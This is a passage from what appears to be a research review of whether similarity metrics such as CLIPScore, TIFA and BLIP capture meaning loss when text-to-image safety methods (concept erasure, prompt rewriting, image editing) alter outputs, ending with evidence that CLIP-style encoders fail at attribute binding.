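J = |N₀ ∩ N| / |N₀ ∪ N|

With K = 5, a prompt that keeps four of its five nearest neighbors scores 4/6, or 0.67, and one that keeps three scores 3/7, or 0.43. The paper's example is "Three golden retrievers", which in the original space is close to "Three dogs" and "Two golden retrievers" and far from a cat. After a collapse, the cat may be among its nearest neighbors.

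Both measures track the lost detail. Across TIFA's categories, DES's TIFA loss has a correlation of −0.86 with its spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbor overlap. Food contracted the most, with a spread ratio of 0.68, and also had the largest TIFA loss. But with only eleven categories, an extreme one like food can account for much of a correlation. Some category scores also look noisy. RECE's score on shapes rose by 8.7 points after safety training, which is unlikely to be a real improvement.

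SAGE is better evidence because it tests what happens when training prevents the collapse. It adds two penalties to DES. The first, max(0, S₀ − S), applies only if the spread S falls below its original value S₀. The second is 1 minus the correlation between old and new similarities, calculated over each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbors. Keeping the old neighborhoods could also restore old links to nudity, so SAGE shifts every embedding toward "nudity" before calculating the new similarities. Without that shift, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3% in a smaller test.

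SAGE recovered most of the lost detail. Its TIFA score was 75.4, and its food score was 83.5, almost as high as the unmodified model's 84.1. Attacks on SAGE succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 1.0% for DES and 67.6% for the unmodified model.

The penalty on spread alone raised DES from 71.6 to 74.5, the penalty on neighbors alone raised it to 76.0, and the two together raised it to 75.4. These results support the diagnosis, but they suggest that the relations between similar prompts matter more than the overall spread. One reason to use both penalties was that this version had a slightly lower attack success rate than the one with only the neighbor penalty.

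But semantic collapse can't fully explain the lost detail. MACE and STEREO don't change the text encoder, yet their TIFA scores still fell by 18.0% and 8.4%. SAGE also worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and the food score from 85.8 to 79.3. AlignGuard's TIFA score there was about the same, at 75.9, but it stopped far fewer attacks.

### Whether CLIPScore missed the damage

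Every method in the table that lost TIFA points also lost CLIPScore, so CLIPScore did not hide the loss of detail. The ten models rank in the same order on both measures, except that DES and Safe Latent Diffusion tie on CLIPScore.

The sizes of the losses agree too. Across the ten models, CLIPScore and TIFA have a correlation of 0.97, and one CLIPScore point corresponds to about four TIFA points. At that rate, DES's one-point drop in CLIPScore should come with a loss of about four TIFA points, which is close to the actual 4.7. The agreement is more impressive because the two scores come from different prompts and pictures.

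For comparisons between methods, the problem was mostly that people misread a one-point drop. A drop of one point from 26.5 is substantial on this scale, since Safe-CLIP, the worst model in the table, lost only 4.2. Yousaf and colleagues interpret such small changes inconsistently. They write that DES "largely maintains" CLIPScore when it falls from 26.5 to 25.5, but they count the rise from 25.5 to 26.2 under their spread penalty as better utility. They also chose the number of neighbors for SAGE using CLIPScore as their only measure of utility.

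The criticism applies more to FID, which is calculated without the prompt. A model that drew excellent pictures of the wrong things could score well on it. DES has a better FID than the unmodified model, and AdvUnlearn has a better FID than Safe Latent Diffusion, although the latter scored 10.8 points higher on TIFA.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of 17 methods and variants for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, offers similar evidence. With AdvUnlearn, FID barely changed, from 17.87 to 18.48, but the model's average over eight tests of composition, such as color, position and number, fell by 36.6%. Its CLIP score on neutral prompts also fell noticeably, from 0.247 to 0.189.

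The two studies also agree closely on how often AdvUnlearn can draw two requested objects together. Komaei Koma and colleagues found a fall from 35.1% to 19.9%, and Yousaf and colleagues found a fall from 34.9% to 20.5%. They disagree about MACE, which scored 24.2% in one study and 8.8% in the other, so not every figure for a single method is this reliable.

The same study shows why percentage changes in CLIPScore are misleading. Of its eight tests, the one on "non-spatial" relations changed least, and Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that this ability is the most stable. But the stability may come from the measure, since Yousaf and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark, label the results of that test CLIPScore. EraseDiff failed almost completely at color (0.010, down from 0.357) but still scored 0.197 on the non-spatial test, down from 0.308. Because a model that gets almost nothing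 right can keep nearly two thirds of its CLIPScore, it makes more sense to judge a drop against a broken model's score than against zero.

The skeptics' view has better support for small differences. DES and Safe Latent Diffusion have the same CLIPScore but differ by 2.3 points on TIFA. The two single-penalty versions of SAGE both have a CLIPScore of 26.2 but have TIFA scores of 74.5 and 76.0. The full version has a higher CLIPScore than either, but its TIFA score is below 76.0. Yousaf and colleagues used one random seed and gave no error bars, so some of these gaps could be noise.

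The researchers also show individual pictures in which a retrained model got a detail wrong, such as a bird's yellow beak or the number and colors of some vases, and the wrong picture got a higher CLIPScore than the right one. This is the failure that matters for verifying a single output. But they chose these examples and did not report how often this happens across the test set.

Their other evidence against CLIPScore is weaker than it looks. They calculated DES's average CLIPScore for each TIFA category and found that it was about 0.30 in every category, even food. This compares the level of CLIPScore with the change in TIFA score. Without the unmodified model's CLIPScore for the same categories, we can't tell whether food's CLIPScore had fallen.

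### What carries over to rewriting

Yousaf and colleagues tested retraining and steering methods, none of which rewrites prompts. A rewriter doesn't change the image model's text encoder, so it can't make the encoder collapse. If a rewritten prompt loses the yellow beak, the language model dropped those words. The TIFA prompts are also all harmless, so the results don't show how much of a risky request survives.

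The findings about measurement apply more broadly. An average CLIPScore can reveal that a system loses a lot of detail, if the reader knows how large a one-point drop is. It is a poor guide to small differences, and possibly to single pictures. This assumes researchers compare the pictures with the user's own prompt. They may not when a system rewrites prompts, and the VALOR paper shows how much that matters.

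### VALOR's rising scores

In the version published at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, Zhao and colleagues report results for four language models and four image models, which makes 16 combinations. They compare the CLIP score after rewriting with the image model's score without VALOR:

- On 452 prompts about intent, such as "prohibited knife brandishing", the score rose in all 16 combinations.
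- On sexual prompts, it rose in 10 of 16.
- On 412 prompts about conduct in places such as temples and memorials, it rose in only 1 of 16.

A rise in the similarity score is good news only if Zhao and colleagues compared the pictures with the users' own prompts. They do not state whether they did, and the formula in their appendix refers only to a "caption", without specifying whether that means the user's prompt.

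The scores don't clearly show whether the pictures were compared with the original prompts or the rewritten ones. PixArt-α, one of the image models, already drew safe pictures for 93.7% of the sexual prompts, so VALOR had little to remove. Yet with DeepSeek as the rewriter, PixArt-α's CLIP score rose from 24.47 to 27.10, the largest rise in the table. That rise is easier to explain if the pictures were compared with the rewritten prompts, which may be plainer and easier to draw. The falls on the conduct prompts are easier to explain if the pictures were compared with the originals, since the new pictures should leave out the offensive act named in the original prompt.

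The missing information also affects the comparison with other methods. On sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhao and colleagues report scores of 27.69 for VALOR and 16.62 for MACE. MACE produces no second text, so its score must come from the original prompts, which describe what MACE is supposed to remove. If VALOR's score comes from its own safe rewrites, the two numbers measure different things and VALOR's lead means very little.

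For "intention" prompts, VALOR instructs the language model to turn the user's input into "standardized prohibition signage" on a neutral background. That makes sense for "naked running is forbidden". But if VALOR put the nurse and soldier prompt in this category because of the words "no weapons", the user could get a sign with a crossed-out gun and no nurse, soldier or hospital. The picture would still match the rewritten prompt very well.

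The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the system to see what they contribute, is the most direct test of whether the CLIP score penalizes unnecessary rewriting. It uses the conduct prompts, of which about 153 are safe and 259 unsafe. The average score was 25.11 with no rewriting, 26.17 with the full system, which rewrites selectively, and 25.84 with a version that rewrote every prompt. So by this measure, rewriting every prompt, including the safe ones, is better than rewriting none and only 0.33 points worse than rewriting selectively.

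If the score compared the pictures with the rewritten prompts, it could not have penalized unnecessary changes, because it never used the original prompts. If it compared them with the original prompts, rewriting made the pictures fit the users' words better on average. That is possible, but the average includes the unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show what happened to the 153 safe ones. Zhao and colleagues criticize the indiscriminate version for "over-sanitization" because of its 100% false positive rate, not its CLIP score.

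Even the direction of the change is uncertain. The main results and the ablation both use DeepSeek with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the same task, but VALOR lowers the CLIP score from 25.23 to 23.36 in the main results and raises it from 25.11 to 26.17 in the ablation. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have used different texts for the two comparisons, or the runs may have differed in some other way. VALOR's two scores differ by 2.81 points, more than eight times the gap between rewriting selectively and rewriting everything.

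## The view that closeness to the original prompt is the wrong target

If someone asks for a picture of a stabbing, the closest match to the request is a picture of a stabbing. A safety step that works has to produce something else, so the result's similarity score against the original prompt will probably fall. The score will also fall if a careless rewriter drops the people or the setting. On this view, a lower score may mean that the rewrite lost harmless parts of the request or that it removed the unsafe content, and a system trained to keep the score high may learn to keep that content. POSI's developers capped their similarity reward partly for this reason.

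### How far the pictures have to move

Lee and colleagues turn part of this argument into a theorem. An image model can draw many pictures from one prompt, so they treat its behavior on a prompt as a probability distribution over pictures. G* is the original model's distribution, and G is the distribution after a safety intervention. U(x) scores how unsafe a picture x is, from 0 to 1, and u(G) is the average of U over pictures drawn from G.

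They measure the distance between the two distributions by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of pictures A:

TV(G, G*) = max over A of |G(A) − G*(A)|

The theorem is that the drop in expected unsafety can't exceed this distance:

u(G*) − u(G) ≤ TV(G, G*)

The proof takes four steps:

1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, let A(t) be the set of pictures with an unsafety score of at least t.
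2. A picture that scores 0.7 belongs to A(t) for every threshold up to 0.7, which is 70% of them. The average unsafety u(G) is therefore the probability G(A(t)), averaged over all thresholds.
3. The same holds for G*, so u(G*) − u(G) is the average over all thresholds of G*(A(t)) − G(A(t)).
4. Total variation is the largest such difference for any set, so none of these differences exceeds it, and neither does their average.

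Suppose the original model has an expected unsafety of 0.60 on some prompt and the developer wants 0.05, SPOT's default limit. The distance must then be at least 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. If every picture is either safe or unsafe, 60 of 100 typical pictures from the original model are unsafe, and an intervention has to replace at least 55 of them. It can leave the other 45 of the 100 unchanged.

If the original model's risk is already below the limit, the required distance is zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that a safety system should change its behavior only on risky prompts. On CoProV2, a collection of prompts on unsafe subjects, SPOT reduced the inappropriate rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.51 to 0.04. If those rates are accurate, any method that achieved this reduction would have an average distance of at least 0.47 from the original model.

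### What the bound leaves open

The theorem determines how many pictures must change, but not what should replace them. An intervention could replace the 55 unsafe pictures with the same scenes without the blood, or with 55 unrelated pictures of fruit. The total variation distance could be 0.55 in both cases, because it treats a picture with one altered detail as no closer to the original than a picture of something else. So the theorem can't distinguish necessary change from drift either.

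The theorem also doesn't prove that similarity scores have to fall. Step 2 of the proof works for any score between 0 and 1, including a suitably scaled CLIPScore. For CLIPScore, the theorem only limits how much the average can change. With a distance of 0.55, the average could fall a lot, stay the same or rise. The reason to expect a fall is that the prompt names something the new picture leaves out.

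As experimental support, Lee and colleagues also plot each safety method's inappropriate rate on unsafe prompts against a measure of how far its images for harmless COCO captions have moved from the original model's. Methods that removed more unsafe content tended to move further on the harmless captions. But this does not test the theorem, which requires no movement on harmless prompts, and the trend more likely reflects how blunt many of the methods are.

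The same confusion affects plots of safety against preservation. Yu and Moon measure preservation by LPIPS, the visual difference from the original model's picture. Their method, SP-Guard, adds clothes to nude figures and replaces blood with harmless red elements. These edits are sensible, but they count against preservation on this measure. When the original model's pictures are mostly unsafe, no method can score perfectly on both safety and preservation.

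### SPOT's search for the nearest safe prompt

If an unsafe request has to change, a natural aim is to change it as little as possible. SPOT therefore looks for the nearest prompt on which the original image model would be safe enough. It measures nearness by the angle between sentence embeddings:

d(c, c′) = arccos[cos(φ(c), φ(c′))]

where φ(c) is the embedding of the original prompt and φ(c′) that of the rewrite. The ideal search would cover every safe prompt, which is impossible, so a language model proposes 16 rewrites at a time for up to three rounds. SPOT ranks them by

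J = d(c, c′) + 20 × max(r(c′) − 0.05, 0)

where r(c′) is a language model's estimate of the rewrite's risk. Lower is better.

The factor of 20 makes safety count for much more than closeness. A rewrite 20 degrees (0.35 radians) from the original with an estimated risk of 0.10 has a J of 0.35 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.35. A rewrite 60 degrees away with an estimated risk of 0.05 has a J of 1.05, so SPOT ranks it higher. An error of five percentage points in the risk estimate can therefore triple the distance that SPOT accepts.

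Once SPOT has changed a prompt, Lee and colleagues judge preservation against what the original image model would generate from the safe prompt, not the unsafe one. This makes sense, since SPOT is meant to prevent what the model would have generated from the unsafe prompt. But SPOT never alters the image model, so its distance from the new standard is zero whichever safe prompt it picks. The theory therefore relies entirely on the angle between two sentence embeddings, which is another similarity score, to preserve meaning.

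The candidates matter as well, because SPOT can only choose from what the language model proposes. SPOT instructs the model to create a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" and to give this priority over the original atmosphere. SPOT therefore searches for the cheerful prompt nearest to the original. Its image checker counts a picture as safe only if it would suit toddlers and shows no conflict, threat or suffering. A faithful picture of a nurse treating a soldier in a field hospital could easily fail. The same instructions give a "COCO-style dataset" as an example of safe content, which probably helps explain why SPOT left nearly all the COCO captions unchanged.

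One example in the paper starts from the prompt "A xenophobic graffiti defaces the wall of a multicultural neighborhood". Lee and colleagues garbled it with several attacks designed to get past safety filters, then gave the results to SPOT. One version still contained most of the main words, and SPOT's rewrite of it begins, "A mural of a diverse community brightens the wall of a sunny neighborhood". The rewrite keeps the wall, the paint and the neighborhood but conveys the opposite message, so it would be useless to someone who wanted to illustrate an article about racism.

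Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving meaning may conflict with the safety limit when the unsafe content is "inseparable from the core intent". For such requests, the nearest safe prompt may still be a different request, and a refusal or a question to the user might be more honest than a picture. Lee and colleagues report FID and CLIPScore only for harmless captions, so their measurements don't show how often this conflict occurs. For the risky prompts that SPOT rewrites, they offer only examples as evidence that meaning is preserved.

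### IPR's falling score

IPR supplies numbers for risky prompts. At each round, a model that handles both images and text looks at the user's original prompt and the latest picture. It either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt, from which the image model draws again. Jeon and colleagues trained it with the reward

R = [1 − q(i)] + β cos(p₀, i)

where q(i) is the Q16 classifier's score for how inappropriate picture i is, p₀ is the original prompt, and the cosine comes from CLIP. A rewrite earns the improvement in R over the previous picture. Keeping the picture earns a fixed bonus of 0.3, which discourages needless rewriting.

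They tested rewriters with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on I2P prompts, for which unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an inappropriate rate of 0.49. The last column is the share of prompts for which the rewriter accepted a picture within the allowed rounds.

| Rewriter | Rounds allowed | Inappropriate rate | BLIP score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 | 0.18 | 0.2329 | 7.9% |
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.15 | 0.2190 | 12.2% |
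| 3 billion | 3 | 0.13 | 0.2122 | 14.8% |
| 7 billion | 1 | 0.19 | 0.2446 | 36.8% |
| 7 billion | 2 | 0.17 | 0.2396 | 78.4% |
| 7 billion | 3 | 0.16 | 0.2385 | 89.0% |

With the smaller rewriter, going from one round to three lowers the inappropriate rate by 0.05 and the BLIP score by 0.0207, or about 9%. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off of putting safety first, but the BLIP score alone isn't enough to confirm that. One of their examples of a good rewrite turns "A cat with a gun on the table" into a cat with a toy water gun. If a rewriter removed the cat as well, the score would presumably fall further, but you couldn't tell from the score whether the missing item was the cat or the gun.

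The newly safe pictures can't account for the whole fall. They make up about 5% of the total, so even if their BLIP scores had started at the average and dropped to zero, the mean would have fallen by only about 0.012. The rest of the fall must come mostly from pictures whose classification didn't change. Some of those may have drifted from the prompt, and others may have become milder without crossing the classifiers' threshold, since Q16's average score also fell, from 0.156 to 0.111.

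The last column points to drift. About half of the original pictures passed the safety classifiers, but the smaller rewriter kept only 7.9% of all the originals in one round. So for at least 40 of every 100 original pictures, it rewrote the prompt even though the picture had passed. Some of those rewrites may have been justified, because the classifiers miss some unsafe pictures and I2P prompts are meant to produce them.

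Comparing the two rewriters gives better evidence. With three rounds, the larger one is almost as safe as the smaller one with two (0.16 against 0.15), but its BLIP score is 0.0195 higher, nearly as much as the smaller rewriter lost between its first and third rounds. With two rounds, the larger rewriter does better on both measures than the smaller one does with one. Much of the smaller rewriter's loss was therefore probably avoidable, and the "trade-off" was partly a weakness of the model. Jeon and colleagues trained each rewriter only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the comparison suggests that similarity scores on risky prompts are better used to compare systems at about the same level of safety.

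### Which safe version to aim for

Another response is to choose a better target than the original prompt. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues study this problem in *SafeR-CLIP* for methods that retrain CLIP itself. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, pulls the embedding of each unsafe caption toward that of one fixed safe caption. The pairs come from the ViSU dataset, for which a language model wrote an unsafe version of each ordinary caption, sometimes straying far from the original. For example, the dataset pairs "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with a safe caption that describes a tasty cake and some fruit on a table.

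The cake caption keeps the table from the gun caption but drops the child, and its CLIP cosine with the gun caption is 0.46. Other safe captions in the dataset score higher, including "A kid sitting at a table with some food", at 0.67, and two more about a child and a table, at 0.65 and 0.66. Safe-CLIP's training treats every caption except the assigned partner as a mismatch, so it can push the gun caption away from these closer alternatives.

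SafeR-CLIP instead compares each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset and picks the one with the highest cosine. It also changes the training objective. For an unsafe picture v, it minimizes

log(1 + exp[cos(v, unsafe caption) − cos(v, safe caption)])

which is large when the picture's embedding is closer to the unsafe caption than to the safe one. This uses similarity in a more sensible way than a single comparison with the original request, because it rewards moving away from the unsafe version and toward an acceptable one at the same time.

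With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeR-CLIP was about as safe as Safe-CLIP. It cut the average rate of unsafe pictures on I2P from 37.1% to 16.0%, while Safe-CLIP cut it to 16.1%. But SafeR-CLIP did less damage to CLIP's general abilities. On 11 image classification benchmarks, the original CLIP averaged 74.3% accuracy, Safe-CLIP 52.2% and SafeR-CLIP 60.2%. Part of this advantage may come from the new objective and a training schedule that starts with easier pairs, rather than from better targets.

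The gain also did little to preserve detail in images. On TIFA, SafeR-CLIP barely beat Safe-CLIP, and both scored far below the unmodified model, so choosing a nearer target evidently isn't enough to keep what users asked for.

In the gun example, cosine similarity easily rules out the cake caption, which scores about 0.2 below the others. The scores of the three captions about a child differ by 0.02 or less, and nothing suggests that these differences reflect what a user would prefer. The highest-scoring caption also adds food, which nobody requested. The request has several valid safe versions, and the nearest one in the embedding space may not be the one the user would choose.

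### Grading intent directly

In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to measure without embeddings how much of the user's intent survives. Their system edits the finished picture instead of the prompt, for up to several rounds. They accept that safety may require looser adherence to the prompt and a lower CLIP score. GPT-4o rates how well each picture still serves the user as Good (3 points), Fair (2) or Poor (1), and the average is the Unsafe Intent Alignment (UIA) score.

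SafeEditor was compared on unsafe prompts with SAFREE, which adjusts generation when it finds risky words, and PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt. The safety column is the share of pictures that GPT-4o judged safe.

| System | Judged safe | UIA score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.26% | 1.790 | 33.57 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 1.878 | 32.55 |
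| SAFREE | 93.84% | 1.862 | 32.34 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 1.688 | 25.06 |

SafeEditor's CLIP score is about one point below the unmodified model's, but its UIA score is higher. This seems to fit the third view, since similarity fell while service to the user's intent improved. But the three safety systems rank in the same order on both scores. The rankings differ only in the comparison with the unmodified model, where removing unsafe content matters most.

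The UIA score is hard to interpret because it combines three criteria. GPT-4o has to consider whether the picture treats the unsafe idea in an abstract or artistic way, whether it fits the user's underlying intent, and whether it offers the user positive emotional value. A blunt, literal picture could match the request perfectly and still get a poor grade because of the other two criteria. The unmodified model's low score may therefore reflect its lack of artistry more than its grasp of intent. The improvement is also small, equivalent to about 9 pictures in 100 moving up one grade, and every system's average is below Fair.

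In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "a real image of a mouth full of bacteria". SafeEditor flags the picture as potentially shocking and replaces it with one that uses abstract, unrealistic textures and colors. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success that conveys the user's meaning in a healthier way. But the user asked for a real image, perhaps for a lesson on dental hygiene, and the scoring instructions reward the system for ignoring that. A useful grade of intent would have to measure whether the picture is what the user asked for separately from whether it is artistic or uplifting.

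### Where closeness is still the right target

Defenders of similarity scores can reply that the argument applies only to the unsafe part of a request. For a harmless prompt, the theorem in the SPOT paper requires no change, so a developer can't excuse a lower score on safety grounds.

Harmless prompts that look risky are the most useful for this purpose because they test whether a system can distinguish harmless scenes from violent ones, which ordinary COCO captions mostly don't test. *AEGIS* (2026) includes prompts such as chopping tomatoes, which involves a knife and a lot of red color, and reports that its method has the highest CLIP scores of those compared.

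Developers do not always accept a low similarity score as evidence against their method. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) reports a slightly lower CLIP score than the best competing methods on harmless prompts. It attributes this partly to CLIP, which "mainly captures coarse-grained text-image alignment", and adds that a lower score is more likely for prompts close to risky subjects, such as prompts about people. The criticism of CLIP may be right, but it would apply equally to a high score. Harmless prompts close to risky subjects are also the ones that an overcautious system is most likely to damage.

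For a mixed request, the reply is to compare the picture with the permitted part alone, such as "a child next to a table" in the gun example. The cake would score badly, the three captions about a child would score well, and leaving out the gun would not lower the score. A second comparison, with the forbidden part, could check that the gun is gone. *SafeGuider* (2025) similarly aims to remove harmful elements while keeping the "safe, intended aspects" of the picture. It measures removal as a rate and, for themes other than sexual content, uses example pictures to show what remains.

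Someone first has to separate the permitted part of the request from the unsafe part. This is easy for a gun on a table but hard for the xenophobic graffiti, because "a wall in a multicultural neighborhood" leaves out the point of the picture. A model can also divide the request incorrectly. If it removed every mention of weapons from the nurse and soldier prompt, it would delete the user's request that there be none. Nothing in that prompt is unsafe, so all of it is permitted and closeness to it is the right target. A similarity score can then help only if the embedding captures that the nurse is treating the soldier and not the reverse.

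## Do the scores register which object has which property?

"A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" contain the same words but describe different pictures. To tell them apart, a model has to connect each property with the object that has it, which researchers call binding. Spatial relations ("a mug on a book") and roles ("a nurse treats a soldier") raise the same problem, because swapping the two nouns changes the picture but not the words used. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that scores from CLIP and similar models capture which words are present much better than how they are arranged.

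### Why matching the words is usually enough

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the cause is contrastive training, in which a model can usually pick the right caption from the subject matter alone. The model can therefore do well while ignoring word order and treating each caption as a "bag of words".

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how weak the incentive to learn word order is. In a simplified version of contrastive training, the model compares a picture with its own caption c and one wrong caption c′. The loss is

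log(1 + exp[S(c′) − S(c)])

where S is a caption's score against the picture. Now take any model and replace its score for each caption with the average score of all captions that contain the same words. The new model can't use word order at all. Lo proves that its average loss exceeds the original model's by at most

(π + π′) log 2 + a remainder

where π is the chance that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the right one, and π′ is the chance that a random wrong caption happens to contain the same words. The remainder is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart.

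The log 2, or about 0.69, is the loss when two captions tie, which happens in the order-blind model only when they share all their words. Suppose one wrong caption in a million shares all its words with the right one. Learning word order would then reduce the average loss by at most 0.0000007, plus the remainder. CLIP's real training compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions at once, so about 3% of pictures would be compared with such a caption in any round. The incentive is therefore larger than in Lo's version, but still small.

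Lo also proves that training penalizes a model very little for always preferring the swapped caption, because it rarely tests that preference. Some models do score below chance on binding tests.

### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for which four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and found a picture for each caption. The two captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gets the text score for a pair if it chooses the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it chooses the right picture for both captions. The group score requires both.

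| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

CLIP's image score is below chance, but this doesn't mean that it prefers the wrong pictures. A model that likes one of the two pictures better whatever the caption gets one choice right and one wrong, so it earns nothing. We can work out how often CLIP chose the right picture for a single caption. It made both choices correctly in 10.5% of the examples. Even if it made one of the two correctly in all the others, its accuracy on single choices would be only

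0.105 + 0.895 / 2 = 0.55

where tossing a coin would give 0.50.

Some of the examples are hard for reasons unrelated to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text. These examples can't explain CLIP's result, because even if the two groups didn't overlap and CLIP failed every example in both, leaving them out would raise its image score only to about 15%.

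Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own benchmark, ARO, is much larger, with more than 50,000 cases. In each case, the model must choose the true caption for one picture. The attribution part swaps the properties of two objects, and the relation part swaps the two objects in a relation. These parts offer two captions per picture, so chance is 50% (*The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, 2023). Two further parts scramble the word order and offer five captions, so chance is 20%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP scored 63% on both attribution and relations, and 60% and 48% on the two scrambled parts.

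SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2023, also tests whether a model can pick the true caption, with chance at 50%. Its wrong captions are fluent and sensible, and each is made by replacing a word, adding one or swapping two. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP scored 80% on replacements, 73% on additions and 62% on swaps, the only type that keeps exactly the same words.

### Answering without the picture

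Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe because a model can solve parts of the earlier tests without using the image. ARO's scrambled captions are ungrammatical, so a text-only model can reject them. It can also reject a grammatical swap if the result is absurd, such as "a sandwich eats a man".

This flaw casts much more doubt on good scores than on bad ones. A shortcut gives a model an extra way to be right, so CLIP's poor results, if anything, overstate its ability. But a model may improve on ARO just by learning what normal captions look like. Koishigarina and colleagues compared CLIP with NegCLIP, a version that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained on rearranged captions. NegCLIP scored 38 points higher on one of ARO's scrambled parts (86% against 48%) but only 13 points higher on SugarCrepe's swaps (75% against 62%). Much of the gain on ARO may have come from recognizing bad grammar.

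### Newer encoders

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, tested several later models on ARO's attribution part, CLEVR-bind and What'sUp. CLEVR-bind uses simple colored shapes, and What'sUp tests whether a model can identify where one object is in relation to another. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ARO attribution | CLEVR-bind | What'sUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
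| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 61.3 | 22.2 | 31.9 |
| BLIP | 59.4 | 11.1 | 24.4 |
| CoCa | 50.8 | 19.2 | 24.5 |
| SigLIP | 48.4 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| NegCLIP | 72.4 | 21.8 | 33.2 |

BLIP, CoCa and SigLIP are newer than CLIP but scored lower on every test. BLIP's result matters for safety rewriting because the POSI and IPR papers rely on BLIP scores, and on this evidence BLIP is no better than CLIP at judging binding.

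The weak results on spatial relations also match earlier findings. *ReCLIP* (2022) tested CLIP on synthetic scenes and found that its scores depended little on whether one object was to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it.

In August 2026, Lo still described strong models of this kind as near chance on Winoground and ARO, and as weakest on SugarCrepe's swaps. "Near chance" slightly understates the ARO results, where CLIP scores above 60% and NegCLIP above 70%. But a model that is wrong about three times in ten when choosing between two options is a poor basis for approving individual rewrites.

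There is less evidence about counting. Winoground includes a few examples, such as three people and two windows versus two people and three windows, but none of SugarCrepe's seven subsets covers counting. Kang and colleagues list counting among CLIP's known weaknesses but leave it out of their study.

### Where the information goes missing

CLIP's embeddings contain information about which object has which property that its similarity scores don't reflect. Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on simple scenes with two objects, and the correct caption scored higher than one with the colors swapped only 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone to identify, for example, the color of the cube. These classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time on combinations of color and object that they had not seen in training. Classifiers for text embeddings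 were right at least 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that both encoders record which color belongs to which object, but in ways that aren't aligned, so the cosine similarity between image and text doesn't capture it.

Such classifiers can find information that the model doesn't use. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) ran a similar test on an image encoder with random weights. The classifier still identified objects with 71% accuracy, compared with 96% when the encoder was CLIP. So some of the success comes from the classifier, though probably not most of it.

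A strong match on one object can also make up for a missing one in the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's scores for prompts like "a cat and a dog" with its scores for each animal separately. The combined score followed the average of the two (a correlation of 0.82) more closely than the lower of the two (0.74), even though a picture must show both animals to satisfy the prompt. For 40% of the object pairs tested, pictures with just one of the objects had the highest average score. Changing "and" to "or" altered the ranking of pictures no more than a rephrasing that kept the meaning. So a picture with a very clear nurse and no soldier could score higher than one with both.

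For comparisons between two texts, Lo measured how far apart 18 encoders place a caption and its color-swapped version. In a space where every embedding has length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine of

1 − d² / 2

The average distance was 0.237 for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which gives a cosine of about 0.97, and 0.299 for SigLIP 2, a more recent encoder, which gives about 0.96. NegCLIP was one of the best at separating the two, but its cosine was still about 0.95.

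The distance also limits how much a swap can change a picture's score, because the cosines between one picture and two texts can't differ by more than the distance between the texts. The limit of 0.237 is large, since image-text cosines usually range only from about 0 to 0.4. CLIP's text encoder therefore separates the captions enough for the scores to differ clearly, but the scores don't, because the picture embeddings are not aligned with the difference between the caption embeddings.

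### Can one embedding space represent binding at all?

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training can solve the problem. They claim to prove that a space of this kind, with unit vectors compared by cosine, can't correctly represent more than one of basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation at once. The argument in the body of the paper is slightly narrower. It shows that a space that represents basic content can't also represent any of the other three.

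For binding, let i(x) be the embedding of a picture of object x, and t(a) the embedding of the word for property a. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A picture of x and y should be close to both objects and far from all others. The best place for it is the sum of i(x) and i(y), scaled to length 1.
2. A red car should stay close to other cars. Its embedding is therefore that of a car with a small shift toward "red", or (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a).
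3. If red is equally typical of both objects, the size of the shift, p, is the same for both. The same goes for q, the shift for the second property, b.
4. A picture in which x has property a and y has property b is therefore proportional to (1 − δ)[i(x) + i(y)] + p t(a) + q t(b).

Swapping a and b between the objects leaves the last expression unchanged, so the two pictures have the same embedding.

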